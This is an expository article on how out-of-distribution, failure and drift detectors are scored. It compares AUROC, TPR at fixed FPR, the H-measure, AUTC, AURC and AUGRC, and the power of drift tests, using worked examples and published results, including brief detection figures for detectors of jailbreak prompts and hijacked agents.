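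For the family with the TPR of 0.114, a slightly lower threshold raised the FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% and the TPR to 1.000. Tehabsim and colleagues measured these FPRs on 500 harmless prompts, so the lower threshold flagged 38 of them instead of 27. The AUROC of 0.942 means that on average 5.8% of harmless prompts outscored a prompt from this family. Nearly all of the family's scores must therefore lie in a narrow band just below the original threshold. If they had been spread out as under detector A, with the same AUROC, the TPR at 5.4% FPR would have been about 0.73. A more varied set of 850 prompts built in the same way gave almost the same result, with an AUROC of 0.940 and a TPR of 0.112, which suggests that the narrow band is not just due to the prompts in this family being very alike.

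The attackers in this study did not try to evade the detectors, and the researchers adapted some of the other detectors themselves. I don't expect the exact percentages to carry over to newer chat models. But the mismatch between AUROC and TPR follows from how the two are calculated, so it could occur with any detector.

### Thresholds carried over to new data

The Dolly result is one case of a more general problem. Suppose the food app launches in a new country, where detector A's scores are 0.5 higher for both food and selfies. The ranking doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 0.92, but the threshold that gave an FPR of 1% now gives 3.4%.

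Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, found a case in which AUROC improved but the threshold missed more errors. They trained groups of four neural networks to find cars in laser scans of roads, and scored each detection by how much the networks disagreed about the car's position. Wrong detections are the positives, and the system rejects any detection that scores above the threshold. AUROC was 0.749 on one driving dataset, nuScenes, and 0.905 on another, KITTI. But when Patel and Jung used the nuScenes threshold on KITTI, the share of wrong detections that the system accepted rose from 8% to about 25%. Scores were lower on KITTI, where the median for correct detections was 0.12 instead of 0.23, so the old threshold was too high.

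They list four reasons why a transferred threshold can let too many errors through:

- the scores of correct and wrong detections overlap more;
- wrong detections are more common;
- all the scores have moved;
- the wrong detections are spread differently over the frames of the recording.

AUROC depends only on how much the scores of correct and wrong detections overlap. In rain, it barely changed (from 0.844 to 0.856), but the average share of a frame's accepted detections that were wrong rose from 0.09 to 0.17, because wrong detections were more common and differently spread.

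Each dataset had its own trained group of networks, so the move from nuScenes to KITTI changed the detector as well as the roads. Patel and Jung also treated each frame as independent in the statistical tests that showed failures, although neighbouring frames show the same cars. When they counted whole recordings instead, they had too few to show that any threshold failed.

Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found that a threshold from training can be too low or too high for new kinds of task. Their detectors look for signs that an attacker has taken control of an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools. One detector had an AUROC of 0.998 and an FPR of 0.1% on the kinds of task it was trained on, and its AUROC was still between 0.904 and 0.959 on five kinds left out of training. But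 with the threshold from training, its FPR rose to 4.6% on medical tasks and 10.6% on web tasks. On banking tasks the threshold was too high, and the TPR fell from about 0.80 to 0.345.

Detectors can have very different false positive rates (FPRs) at the same threshold. *REALIS* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images at their default threshold of 0.5. The average FPR was 16%, but some detectors flagged less than 1% of real images and one flagged up to 59%.

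An engineer could measure how well a threshold transfers between data sources before choosing a detector. *Gate AI* (2026), a product's own evaluation report, finds the threshold that gives the target FPR on each source, and reports the standard deviation of the differences from the shared threshold. A small value suggests that one threshold will work for all sources. But multiplying every score by ten also multiplies this value by ten. The FPR that the shared threshold gives on each source doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, and is easier to interpret.

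### TPR at a low FPR, and partial AUROC

The simplest remedy is to report the TPR at an FPR the user can tolerate. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting it separately for each attack family, particularly at an FPR of 1%. At that FPR, no internal-signal detector in their study had an average TPR above 0.416, although average AUROCs were as high as 0.962.

The threshold comes from normal data alone, as it does for FPR95 when ID is the positive class, so it can stay the same for every OOD dataset. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, criticize benchmarks for fitting a new threshold to each OOD dataset, which nobody can do in practice.

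The disadvantage is that everything depends on one point of the curve. A TPR of 0.114 at an FPR of 5.4% would lead a reader to write the detector off for that family, and a TPR of 1.000 at 7.6% would make it look perfect. The result can also depend on details of the set-up. On the chat model Mistral, the TPR for this family at the 5% setting varied from 0.000 to 1.000 when Tehabsim and colleagues redrew MTK's reference prompts. (With few normal test inputs, the threshold itself is also uncertain.)

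*Partial AUROC* is instead the area under the ROC curve over a range of FPRs, from zero to a limit *f*. Dividing it by *f* gives the average TPR over that range. With a limit of 5%, the average TPR is 0.48 for detector A and 0.79 for detector B, which matches B's advantage at low FPRs.

Averaging the TPR over a range of FPRs softens the jump, but the range's upper limit still has to be chosen. For the family in the prompt study, the average TPR up to an FPR of 5% is at most 0.114. Up to an FPR of 10%, the two published points imply an average between 0.26 and 0.52.

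Partial AUROC also doesn't help an engineer who must catch 95% of selfies. The area starts at an FPR of zero, so it includes B's early lead whatever the limit. A's area matches B's only when the limit reaches about 100%, even though A has the higher TPR from an FPR of 22% onwards. That engineer needs FPR95, or an area restricted to high TPRs.

### Hand's H-measure

The statistician David Hand proposed a metric based on costs. Let *c* be the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of one false alarm and one miss, so that *c* = 0.9 means a false alarm costs nine times as much as a miss. If π is the prevalence, the expected cost per input at threshold *t* is

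*Q*(*t*, *c*) = *c* (1 − π) FPR(*t*) + (1 − *c*) π (1 − TPR(*t*)).

For each *c*, the H-measure uses the threshold with the lowest cost. It then averages these costs over a distribution *u*(*c*), which represents uncertainty about the cost ratio, and compares the average with the cost of flagging everything or nothing, whichever is cheaper:

H = 1 − ∫ minₜ *Q*(*t*, *c*) *u*(*c*) d*c* / ∫ min[ *c*(1 − π), (1 − *c*)π ] *u*(*c*) d*c*.

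A perfect detector has an H-measure of 1 and a useless one has 0.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, call AUROC "fundamentally incoherent" because it can also be written as an average of minimum costs, but with a distribution of *c* that depends on the detector's scores. Ranking A and B by AUROC then amounts to assuming different costs for A and B, although the costs of a mistake depend on the food app, not the detector.

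Hand's original default for *u*(*c*) was the Beta(2, 2) distribution, a symmetric hump centred on *c* = 0.5. With equal numbers of selfies and food photographs, it gives H = 0.58 for A and 0.68 for B, so the H-measure separates two detectors that AUROC cannot. Whether it picks the right one depends on the real costs:

| Relative costs, with π = 0.5 | Lowest cost, A | Lowest cost, B |
|---|---|---|
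| False alarm costs nine times a miss | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Miss costs nine times a false alarm | 0.035 | 0.050 |

In the bottom row, B is so poor at catching the last few selfies that flagging every upload gives it the lowest loss. Practical calculations of the H-measure include such options by taking the convex hull of the ROC curve, which bridges the curve's dips with straight lines. *Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time* (2021) notes that this makes the underlying classifier look better than it is, unless its user modifies it to match the hull.

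For data with very unequal classes, Hand and Anagnostopoulos later proposed a different default, Beta(π + 1, 2 − π), which peaks at *c* = π. If one upload in a thousand is a selfie, the most likely cost ratio under this default makes a miss 999 times as costly as a false alarm. That might suit screening for a dangerous disease, but it is a poor fit for an app whose moderators already get more false alarms than they can handle.

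Defenders of AUROC object to inventing a cost distribution. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) reports their reply that AUROC is consistent without one, under slightly different assumptions. One such assumption is that a user picks an FPR at random between 0% and 100%. AUROC is then the user's average TPR, by the definition of the area. This assumption is the same for every detector, so calling AUROC "incoherent" seems too strong. The assumption is still strange, because nobody would choose an FPR of 70%.

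An engineer who knows the cost ratio and the prevalence can compute *Q* directly and doesn't need either average. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) describes the H-measure as an extension of that calculation to cases where the cost ratio is uncertain. The H-measure is useful when someone can justify the choice of *u*(*c*), and much less useful when *u*(*c*) is left at a default.

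### AUTC

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues were worried that AUROC doesn't measure the size of the gap between ID and OOD scores. Two detectors can both have an AUROC of 100% even if one leaves a wide gap and the other leaves almost none. With the narrow gap, a small error in the threshold causes many mistakes.

Their metric, the Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC), requires scores between 0 and 1. They plot the FPR and the false-negative rate (FNR, the share of OOD inputs missed) against the threshold, and average the areas under the two curves:

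AUTC = ½ (area under the FPR curve + area under the FNR curve).

A lower AUTC is better, with 0% for a perfect detector and 50% for a random one. In simulations, three detectors with an AUROC of 100% had AUTCs of 5%, 29% and 43%.

The formula can be made much simpler. A food photograph with score *s* counts as a false positive at every threshold from 0 to *s*, so it adds a width of *s* to the FPR curve. The area under that curve is therefore the mean ID score. By the same reasoning, the area under the FNR curve is one minus the mean OOD score. So

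AUTC = ½ [ 1 − (mean OOD score − mean ID score) ].

AUTC depends only on the distance between two averages. The ten uploads used earlier to calculate AUROC had a mean score of 0.70 for selfies and 0.348 for food, which gives an AUTC of 0.324. Applying an increasing function to all ten scores keeps their order but changes the averages:

| New score | AUROC | AUTC |
|---|---|---|
| *s* (unchanged) | 0.833 | 0.324 |
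| *s*² | 0.833 | 0.335 |
| *s*/10 | 0.833 | 0.482 |
| 1 / (1 + e^(−20(*s* − 0.4))) | 0.833 | 0.211 |

If the engineer transforms the threshold along with the scores, the detector flags the same uploads in every row. Yet the detector in the third row is barely better than random by AUTC, and the one in the last row is the best of the four. Another option is to replace each score by the share of normal inputs that score lower. The mean ID score is then 0.5 and the mean OOD score equals the AUROC, so AUTC becomes 0.75 − AUROC/2. Detectors A and B both get 0.29, and AUTC provides no information beyond AUROC.

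This sensitivity is a fault when comparing detectors that produce scores on different scales, such as distances, densities and reconstruction errors. Evaluators have to rescale these scores to the range from 0 to 1. If they divide by the largest score, one extreme input can shrink all the others, with the same effect as dividing by ten in the table. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) treats the raw scores of different detectors as not directly comparable. Instead, it sets thresholds for a target FPR and reports AUROC, FPR and FNR.

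AUTC's sensitivity to transformations of the scores is reasonable when the scale and threshold are fixed, as with the image detectors that come with a default threshold of 0.5. A transformation then changes which inputs the detector flags. Even so, the FPR and FNR at 0.5 would measure the detector's errors more directly, because AUTC gives equal weight to all thresholds between 0 and 1.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tried AUTC on two real detectors, ODIN and SNGP, with CIFAR-10 as ID. They also reported the share of OOD images each detector missed at a threshold that flags 5% of ID images. All figures are percentages.

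| OOD dataset | AUROC, ODIN / SNGP | AUTC, ODIN / SNGP | OOD images missed, ODIN / SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 99.1 / 97.4 | 33.6 / 26.4 | 4.3 / 14.1 |
| LSUN | 97.9 / 99.1 | 35.2 / 16.1 | 11.4 / 5.0 |
| SVHN | 89.9 / 99.1 | 40.4 / 18.3 | 50.9 / 5.0 |

SNGP has a better AUTC than ODIN on all three datasets, but it misses three times as many images on TinyImageNet. The detector with the higher AUROC misses fewer images in every row.

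Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out in AUTC's favour that moving the shared threshold affected each detector most on the dataset where its AUTC was worst. But each detector's AUROC was also worst on that dataset. They recommend AUTC as a complement to other metrics, acknowledge that it depends on the scale of the scores, and leave open whether wider separation makes a detector more robust. Two detectors are too few to settle that, and so far I see no strong reason to use AUTC to choose between methods with different kinds of score.

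### The case for keeping AUROC

AUROC helps an engineer work out why a detector fails at its threshold. On Llama-3, another detector, HiddenDetect, caught none of the prompts at the 5% setting in the family that MTK mostly missed. MTK's AUROC on that family was 0.918 and HiddenDetect's was 0.090. HiddenDetect ranked most harmless prompts above the harmful ones, which no reasonable threshold can fix. MTK ranked the family well, so it might catch these prompts at a somewhat higher FPR. Tehabsim and colleagues keep AUROC as a complementary measure for this reason.

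AUROC's insensitivity to shifted scores is also useful when the engineer can set a new threshold on local normal data. In the driving study, the rise in AUROC from 0.749 to 0.905 correctly reflected better ranking, and Patel and Jung note that choosing a threshold on the new data compensates for shifted scores.

A drop in AUROC, on the other hand, suggests that recalibration won't help. In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, Rashidi (2026) tested detectors of unusual events in surveillance video. The average AUROC was 0.704 when training and test footage came from the same dataset and 0.499, or chance, when they came from different ones. At a TPR of 90%, the median number of false alarms was 26,406 per hour even on the same dataset. An AUROC of 0.704 was already too low to suggest a good detector, and the count is large partly because it treats each of 36,000 frames per hour as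 a separate decision.

Metrics at a single threshold can also mislead. *REALIS* ranked detectors by AUROC and by F1, which combines precision and recall at the default threshold, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.35 on one part of the data. But the detector ranked second by F1 even though it flagged 59% of the real images, because F1 doesn't count the normal inputs that a detector correctly leaves unflagged.

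The same detector often scores best on both AUROC and FPR95. In Mittag and colleagues' benchmark, this was true for eight of the nine faults. For the ninth, the detector with the lower FPR95 also had the lower AUROC, which can happen only if the ROC curves cross.

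## Should a detector be scored on novelty or on the errors it prevents?

Computing a TPR or an AUROC requires deciding which inputs the detector should flag. In OOD benchmarks, that depends only on an input's origin. An engineer who mainly wants to stop the app from showing wrong labels might instead count every misclassified photograph as a positive. Researchers call this second task *failure detection*. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their detector on both tasks in 2016, but the two have mostly had separate benchmarks since.

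Scoring a detector on novelty often gives a different result from scoring it on the errors it prevents. Suppose the food app has learned to recognize dishes in daylight. Five people upload photographs to it, and two detectors, C and D, score each upload.

| Upload | Classifier's label | From another distribution? | Label wrong? | Score, C | Score, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ramen in daylight | ramen | no | no | 0.05 | 0.10 |
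| udon in daylight | ramen | no | yes | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| ramen by candlelight | ramen | yes | no | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| curry by candlelight | stew | yes | yes | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| selfie | pancake | yes | yes | 0.80 | 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.5, C flags exactly the three uploads that the classifier gets wrong. On an OOD benchmark that counts changes of lighting as OOD, C still makes two errors, missing the candlelit ramen and raising a false alarm on the udon. D makes no errors on that benchmark, but in the app it withholds a correct label for the candlelit ramen and lets the udon through as ramen. C has an AUROC of 0.83 for novelty and 1.00 for failures, and D has the reverse.

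### The case for scoring failures

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that most OOD research does not test detectors against its own stated goal. Papers in the field usually present that goal as catching classifiers' silent failures on unfamiliar data, but then measure how well a detector separates two datasets, without checking which predictions were wrong.

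Origin is also a vague criterion when the classes stay the same. Benchmark builders have to decide how dim the light must be before a bowl of ramen counts as OOD, and they will decide differently. It is much easier to check whether the classifier called it ramen. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells apes from bears. A house number is clearly outside its training data, but an ape of a breed missing from the training set could be counted as inside or outside, and the classifier may well recognize it as an ape.

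Their second complaint is about test data. OOD benchmarks mostly use new classes, and studies of misclassification mostly use ordinary test images. Few studies of either kind test the shifts in between, such as corrupted images or unfamiliar varieties of a known class, even though these probably cause many errors in practice.

Failure detectors can be hard to compare because some of them change the classifier. A method may need an extra term in the training objective, for example, and the retrained classifier then makes different mistakes, which are the positives its detector is scored on. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 photographs wrong, and its detector has an AUROC of 0.90 for telling wrong predictions from right ones. A new training method adds 100 mistakes so obvious that the detector ranks them as more likely to be wrong than any other prediction. If it ranks the other photographs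 as well as before, the extra mistakes raise the AUROC to 0.95, the average of 0.90 for the old mistakes and 1.00 for the new ones.

Jaeger and colleagues therefore want a single score that reflects both the classifier's accuracy and how well the detector ranks inputs. They take one from research on *selective classification*, in which a classifier may decline to answer.

### Selective risk, coverage and AURC

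At a given threshold, the app accepts every photograph that scores below it and withholds the rest. Two quantities describe the result:

coverage = number accepted / number of all inputs

selective risk = number accepted and wrong / number accepted.

Lowering the threshold reduces coverage and, if the detector is good, also reduces selective risk. The *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverages, so a lower AURC is better.

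Suppose an app orders ten food photographs by score, starting with the least unusual, and its classifier is wrong about the first and the last. After accepting five photographs, it has a coverage of 0.5 and a selective risk of 1/5. Averaging over the ten possible coverages gives

AURC = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/9 + 2/10) / 10 ≈ 0.303.

Jaeger and colleagues used AURC to compare detectors from all the separate fields on six image datasets, including tissue samples and wildlife photographs. They tested each detector on ordinary test images and several kinds of shift. The table shows some of their results for a vision transformer (a large pretrained image network) trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. It compares the largest-probability detector with the Mahalanobis distance, then a leading OOD detector. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's internal features lie from those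 of the nearest training class. Values are AURC multiplied by 1,000.

| Test images | Largest probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary test images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| unseen varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| new classes, from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| new classes, from Tiny ImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| house numbers, from SVHN | 456 | 470 |

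A typical OOD benchmark includes only the last three rows, and the Mahalanobis distance wins two of them. It loses the first three, and its AURC on unseen varieties of known classes is more than twice as high. No published method in the study beat the largest-probability baseline over a realistic range of shifts.

Rounding had put the baseline at a disadvantage in earlier work. The transformer was so confident on CIFAR-10 that, in the usual 32-bit arithmetic, its largest probability rounded to exactly 1 for most inputs, so many inputs had tied scores. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the baseline's AUROC for detecting failures from 0.859 to 0.949.

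AURC and AUROC also ranked two methods differently. ConfidNet, a network trained to predict whether the classifier is right, had a higher AUROC for failures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many runs of the classifier with random units switched off. But the averaging also made the classifier more accurate, which improves AURC, and dropout had the better AURC on both datasets (5.23 against 5.32 on CIFAR-10 and 67.0 against 72.7 on CIFAR-100, where lower is better).

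These experiments are from 2022 and used small networks alongside the transformer, so the ranking of methods may have changed since. Even if it has, the table shows that a detector can do well on new classes and badly on everything else.

### From AURC to AUGRC

Two years later, a team that included several of the same researchers showed that AURC can improve when both the classifier and the detector get worse (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*).

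Compare the app above with a second one that is wrong about the fourth, fifth and sixth photographs it accepts:

| | Wrong predictions, by order of acceptance | Accuracy | AUROC for failures | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First app | 1st, 10th | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.100 |
| Second app | 4th, 5th, 6th | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.165 |

The second app is less accurate and ranks its failures worse, yet it has the better AURC. A single mistake at the top of the order raises the first app's AURC. When an app has accepted only one photograph and got it wrong, its selective risk is 100%, and that mistake keeps the selective risk high while the number of accepted photographs is small. With *N* photographs, moving a mistake from place *k* + 1 to place *k* adds 1/(*Nk*) to AURC, so moving it from second place to first adds 5,000 times as much as moving it from place 5,001 to place 5,000.

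Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with

generalized risk = number accepted and wrong / number of all inputs.

The denominator no longer depends on the threshold, so moving a mistake up by one place costs 1/*N*² wherever it happens. The average over all coverages is the *area under the generalized risk-coverage curve* (AUGRC). It is the average share of inputs that end up as silent failures, meaning wrong predictions that the detector accepts. (The values in the table come from joining the points of the curve with straight lines.)

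AUGRC follows directly from the classifier's accuracy, written acc, and the AUROC for failures. Traub and colleagues derive the formula by integration, but there is a shorter way. Draw two photographs at random, and use the score of the second as the threshold. If there are no ties, the resulting coverage is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so averaging over the second photograph is the same as averaging over coverage. AUGRC is therefore the probability that the first photograph is misclassified and scores lower than the second. This can happen in two ways:

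- The classifier is wrong about both photographs, which has probability (1 − acc)². Either one is equally likely to have the lower score, so this case contributes ½(1 − acc)².
- The classifier is wrong about the first and right about the second, which has probability (1 − acc) × acc. The wrong one scores lower with probability 1 − AUROC, because AUROC is the probability that it scores higher.

Adding the two gives

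AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)².

For the first app, that is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 + ½ × 0.04 = 0.100, as in the table.

The formula also deals with the training method that added 100 obvious mistakes:

| | Accuracy | AUROC for failures | Ranking term | Accuracy term | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| After | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.028 |

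The better ranker has twice the AUGRC. Its ranking term is slightly smaller, but its accuracy term is four times as large, because that term grows with the square of the error rate. Even a perfect detector cannot remove the accuracy term, because if the classifier labels 80% of photographs correctly, any coverage above 80% includes some mistakes. Perfect ranking would lower the better ranker's AUGRC to 0.020, still worse than the more accurate system's 0.014. The more accurate system's AUGRC would rise to 0.028 only if its AUROC dropped to about 0.74.

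This penalty is reasonable here because the new training method has no benefit at any coverage. The model still makes the old mistakes, and fewer correct predictions are accepted before them.

### How much difference does the choice of area make?

Traub and colleagues recomputed the earlier benchmark with AUGRC. The top three of the 13 methods changed on five of the six datasets, and resampling the test images 500 times suggested that these changes were not due to chance.

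On CIFAR-10, they traced one reversal to individual images. A score from DeepGamblers, which trains a classifier with the option to abstain, ranked eighth by AURC but third by AUGRC, while a dropout method ranked fifth by AURC and seventh by AUGRC. DeepGamblers had the more accurate classifier and ranked failures better, but 4 of its 446 wrong predictions were among its most confident, which pushed up its AURC. Those four images were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC was partly measuring labelling errors in CIFAR-10.

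ConfidNet's defeat, on the other hand, doesn't depend on the metric. Dropout also has the better AUGRC on both datasets.

A clinic that accepts only the most certain tenth of predictions has reason to treat a confident mistake as worse than a hesitant one, because even a few confident mistakes matter a great deal there. It can report the selective risk at a coverage of 10%, which describes its situation better than any average. Traub and colleagues recommend selective risk for this purpose, because a patient can learn from it how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong, but they object to averaging it over thresholds.

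AUGRC and AUROC rank detectors identically when every detector under comparison uses the same fixed classifier. Accuracy is then the same for all of them, so AUGRC is a linear function of AUROC. AUGRC adds to the comparison only when the classifiers differ, as they do when a detector requires retraining.

Like AUROC, AUGRC also averages over operating points that nobody would choose, such as withholding 95% of all labels. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for cases in which some coverages are irrelevant. Because AUGRC combines accuracy and ranking, a better score doesn't show which of them improved, whereas measures of safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost separate such effects.

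### Are the detectors themselves aimed at novelty?

The choice of target matters because, in theory, novelty detection and failure detection need different scores. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the best score for OOD detection, the density ratio, doesn't depend on the classifier or even on the correct labels. The best score for deciding when to withhold a prediction is the probability that the prediction is wrong. For example, a common dish that looks just like another common dish has a low density ratio but a high probability of error.

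They also tested fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H, the CIFAR-10 test set with about fifty human labels per image. The repeated labels let them separate avoidable error, which they call regret, from error that no classifier could avoid because people disagree about the image. The ranking of methods by OOD detection was almost unrelated to their ranking by regret, with a correlation of 0.18 when the OOD images resembled the ID images and 0.04 when they did not. The ranking by selective prediction, which counts all errors, had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking by regret. If all these figures describe the same rankings, the correlation between the OOD detection and selective prediction rankings is at most about 0.45. On a dataset of faces labelled by age, the correlations between the OOD detection and regret rankings were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47.

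Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, also see a mismatch, but they blame the detectors. They consider it sensible to ask whether an input comes from another distribution, but most detectors rely on a classifier trained only to tell the known classes apart. Some measure whether the input's features are far from those of the training data, and others measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose, but neither is the same as measuring whether the input is OOD.

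In one experiment, a classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was tested with dogs as the OOD class. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had not required the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats, so it gave them similar features. Neither changing the threshold nor computing a different score from the same features can fix this.

Li and colleagues estimated how much information is missing by training a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images. A real detector could not do this because it has no OOD examples. Even this classifier could not separate the two groups cleanly on the harder datasets. Where the features did contain the information, most of it was in a few directions. Keeping only the best directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average, but the best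 directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. Li and colleagues also argue that larger models, ensembles and training on sample outliers do not remove the basic problem.

Scoring detectors on the classifier's errors would answer only part of this criticism. When a detector flags the udon because the classifier can't decide between udon and ramen, Li and colleagues count the flag as a mistake because udon is a familiar dish, though it gives the app's users a useful warning. But a dog that the classifier confidently calls a cat is both novel and misclassified, so a detector that misses it fails whether it is scored on novelty or on errors.

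### A materials benchmark with AUROCs near chance

Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) report results for both targets in the *MOOD* benchmark. They tested 15 detectors on neural networks that predict properties of materials, such as refractive index or stiffness, from their atomic structure. They divided the materials by composition or crystal structure, trained each network on the larger group, and treated the smaller group as OOD. For example, a network might train on everything except halides (compounds that contain elements such as chlorine) and then make predictions for halides.

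All 15 detectors were close to useless at detecting novelty. The best averaged an AUROC of 0.531 over 264 combinations of task, network and split. On three of the five prediction tasks, even a classifier trained on ID and OOD labels did no better than chance on average, which suggests that the networks had not kept the information that distinguishes the groups.

Yu and colleagues then examined how much the prediction error falls when eight of the detectors withhold the materials they score as most unusual. These networks predict numbers, so risk here means the average size of the error. The researchers rescaled AURC into a measure called *selective prediction effectiveness* (SPE), which is 0 for withholding predictions at random and 1 for withholding the worst predictions first. Five of the detectors illustrate the result:

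| Detector | Mean AUROC for novelty | Mean SPE | Settings with SPE above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.526 | 0.35 | 98.8% |
| Kernel PCA | 0.512 | 0.37 | 99.2% |
| Isolation forest | 0.502 | 0.35 | 99.2% |
| Embedding norm | 0.500 | 0.14 | 69.3% |
| One-class SVM | 0.496 | 0.32 | 99.6% |

The one-class SVM, which draws a boundary around the training data, was no better than chance at finding OOD materials. Yet withholding the materials it scored highest reduced the error more than random withholding did in almost every setting. The embedding norm, which measures the length of the vector a network uses to represent a material, had almost the same AUROC as the SVM but less than half its SPE.

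One reason for the contrast is that in 111 of the 264 settings, the average error on OOD materials was no larger than on ID materials. One network that predicts resistance to compression had an average error of 0.060 on ID materials and 0.059 on halides. For the same type of network predicting resistance to shearing, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.266. Failing to flag halides therefore matters little in the first case and a great deal in the second, but the novelty AUROC penalizes it equally in both. Among the settings where the OOD error was larger, AUROC tended to be higher when the gap between OOD and ID error was wider. A whole batch of data can also shift without any loss of accuracy.

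The benefit was modest. The best detector's average SPE of 0.37 means that it achieved 37% of the improvement that perfect knowledge of the errors would allow, and Yu and colleagues stress that most unreliable predictions remain unflagged. The SPE figures come from a single training run of each network, whereas the AUROCs are averages over three. The results show that a detector's scores can still be useful when its AUROC for novelty is 0.5, but they don't justify relying on these detectors in a laboratory.

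### When novelty matters in its own right

The two targets agree on inputs that belong to none of the known classes. For example, any dish the food app names for a selfie is wrong. Jaeger and colleagues therefore count every input from a new class as a failure by definition. Benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 against SVHN thus contain real failures, but they fall short as tests of failure detection because they leave out other kinds of failure and treat a misclassified ID image as one the detector should accept.

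For tests on new classes, Jaeger and colleagues propose removing misclassified ID images. Otherwise a detector loses points for flagging them under the novelty target or accepting them under the failure target, even though the test is meant to measure how well it finds new classes. In the table of five uploads, this would remove the udon.

Some users care more about novelty than about errors. An ecologist who monitors a forest with automatic cameras would want to know when a species appears there for the first time, but may not mind if the classifier confuses two common kinds of deer in blurry photos. If the detector gave both kinds of image equally high scores, the ecologist would have to search for the new species among hundreds of photos of deer. Failure detection counts both as positives of equal value, so a detector that finds new species can get the same score as one that finds only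 misclassified deer.

Failure labels also depend on one classifier and on the labels in the test set. When the engineer retrains the classifier, it gets some photographs wrong that it used to get right, so the engineer has to repeat the evaluation. Novelty labels stay the same whichever classifier the engineer uses. A correct prediction on a shifted input may also be partly luck. If the app recognizes 60 of 100 dishes photographed by candlelight, a detector scored on failures should accept those 60, although a cautious designer might prefer that the app withhold labels for candlelit photographs until there is more evidence.

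Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that much of anomaly detection has no classifier whose errors could be counted. A factory monitoring a machine for unusual vibrations may have no labels apart from a record of normal operation. Novelty is then the only available target, and the engineer still has to find out which unusual vibrations matter.

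## How are tests for a shift in a batch of data scored?

The null hypothesis of a two-sample test is that the batch and the reference data come from the same distribution. The test's significance level is its FPR over batches, so at a level of 0.05, one unshifted batch in twenty triggers an alarm. The test's *power* is its TPR, the share of shifted batches that trigger an alarm. The engineer chooses the significance level, and power depends on that level, the size of the batch and the strength of the shift.

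Suppose the food app measures the brightness of each photograph, on a scale where the standard deviation is 1, and the reference set is so large that its mean is practically exact. The mean of a batch of *m* photographs then has a standard error of 1/√*m*. At level 0.05, the test raises an alarm when the batch mean is more than 1.96 standard errors from the reference mean, in either direction. If the true mean has moved by δ, the batch mean is on average δ√*m* standard errors away, so

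power ≈ Φ( δ√*m* − 1.96 ).

Φ(0.84) is 0.80, so a power of 80% requires δ√*m* = 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. Detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations with that power therefore takes *m* = (2.80/0.2)² = 196 photographs. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many, or 784.

| Batch size | No shift | Shift of 0.1 | Shift of 0.2 | Shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
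| 50 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| 196 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The power of this test can take almost any value between 0.05 and 1, depending on the strength of the shift and the batch size. A curve of power against strength of shift, for each of several batch sizes, is therefore more useful than a single figure. *ASK-NN* (2026), which proposes a test for text data, plots power for 20 strengths of shift, but with the sample size fixed at 250 on each side.

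A small reference set also costs power, because its own mean is uncertain. With *n* reference photographs and *c* = 2.80, the batch size needed is

*m* = *c*²*n* / (*n*δ² − *c*²).

*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) gives a formula of the same form for the frequencies of categories. In the brightness example, using 1,000 reference photographs raises the required batch size from 196 to about 244. With 196 or fewer reference photographs, no batch is large enough.

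The paper advises engineers to conclude nothing from a test that detects no shift until they have calculated its power for the smallest shift that matters to them. If that power is below 0.80, the paper calls the result uninformative. The cutoff is a convention. With a power of 0.80, the test is 4.75 times as likely to detect nothing when the shift is absent as when it is present (0.95 against 0.20). With a power of 0.50, it is 1.9 times as likely, so the result is still some evidence against the shift, though weak.

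### The same test every day

If the engineer runs this test once a day and the data never shifts, the test raises about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05). The chance of at least one in the first month is 79%.

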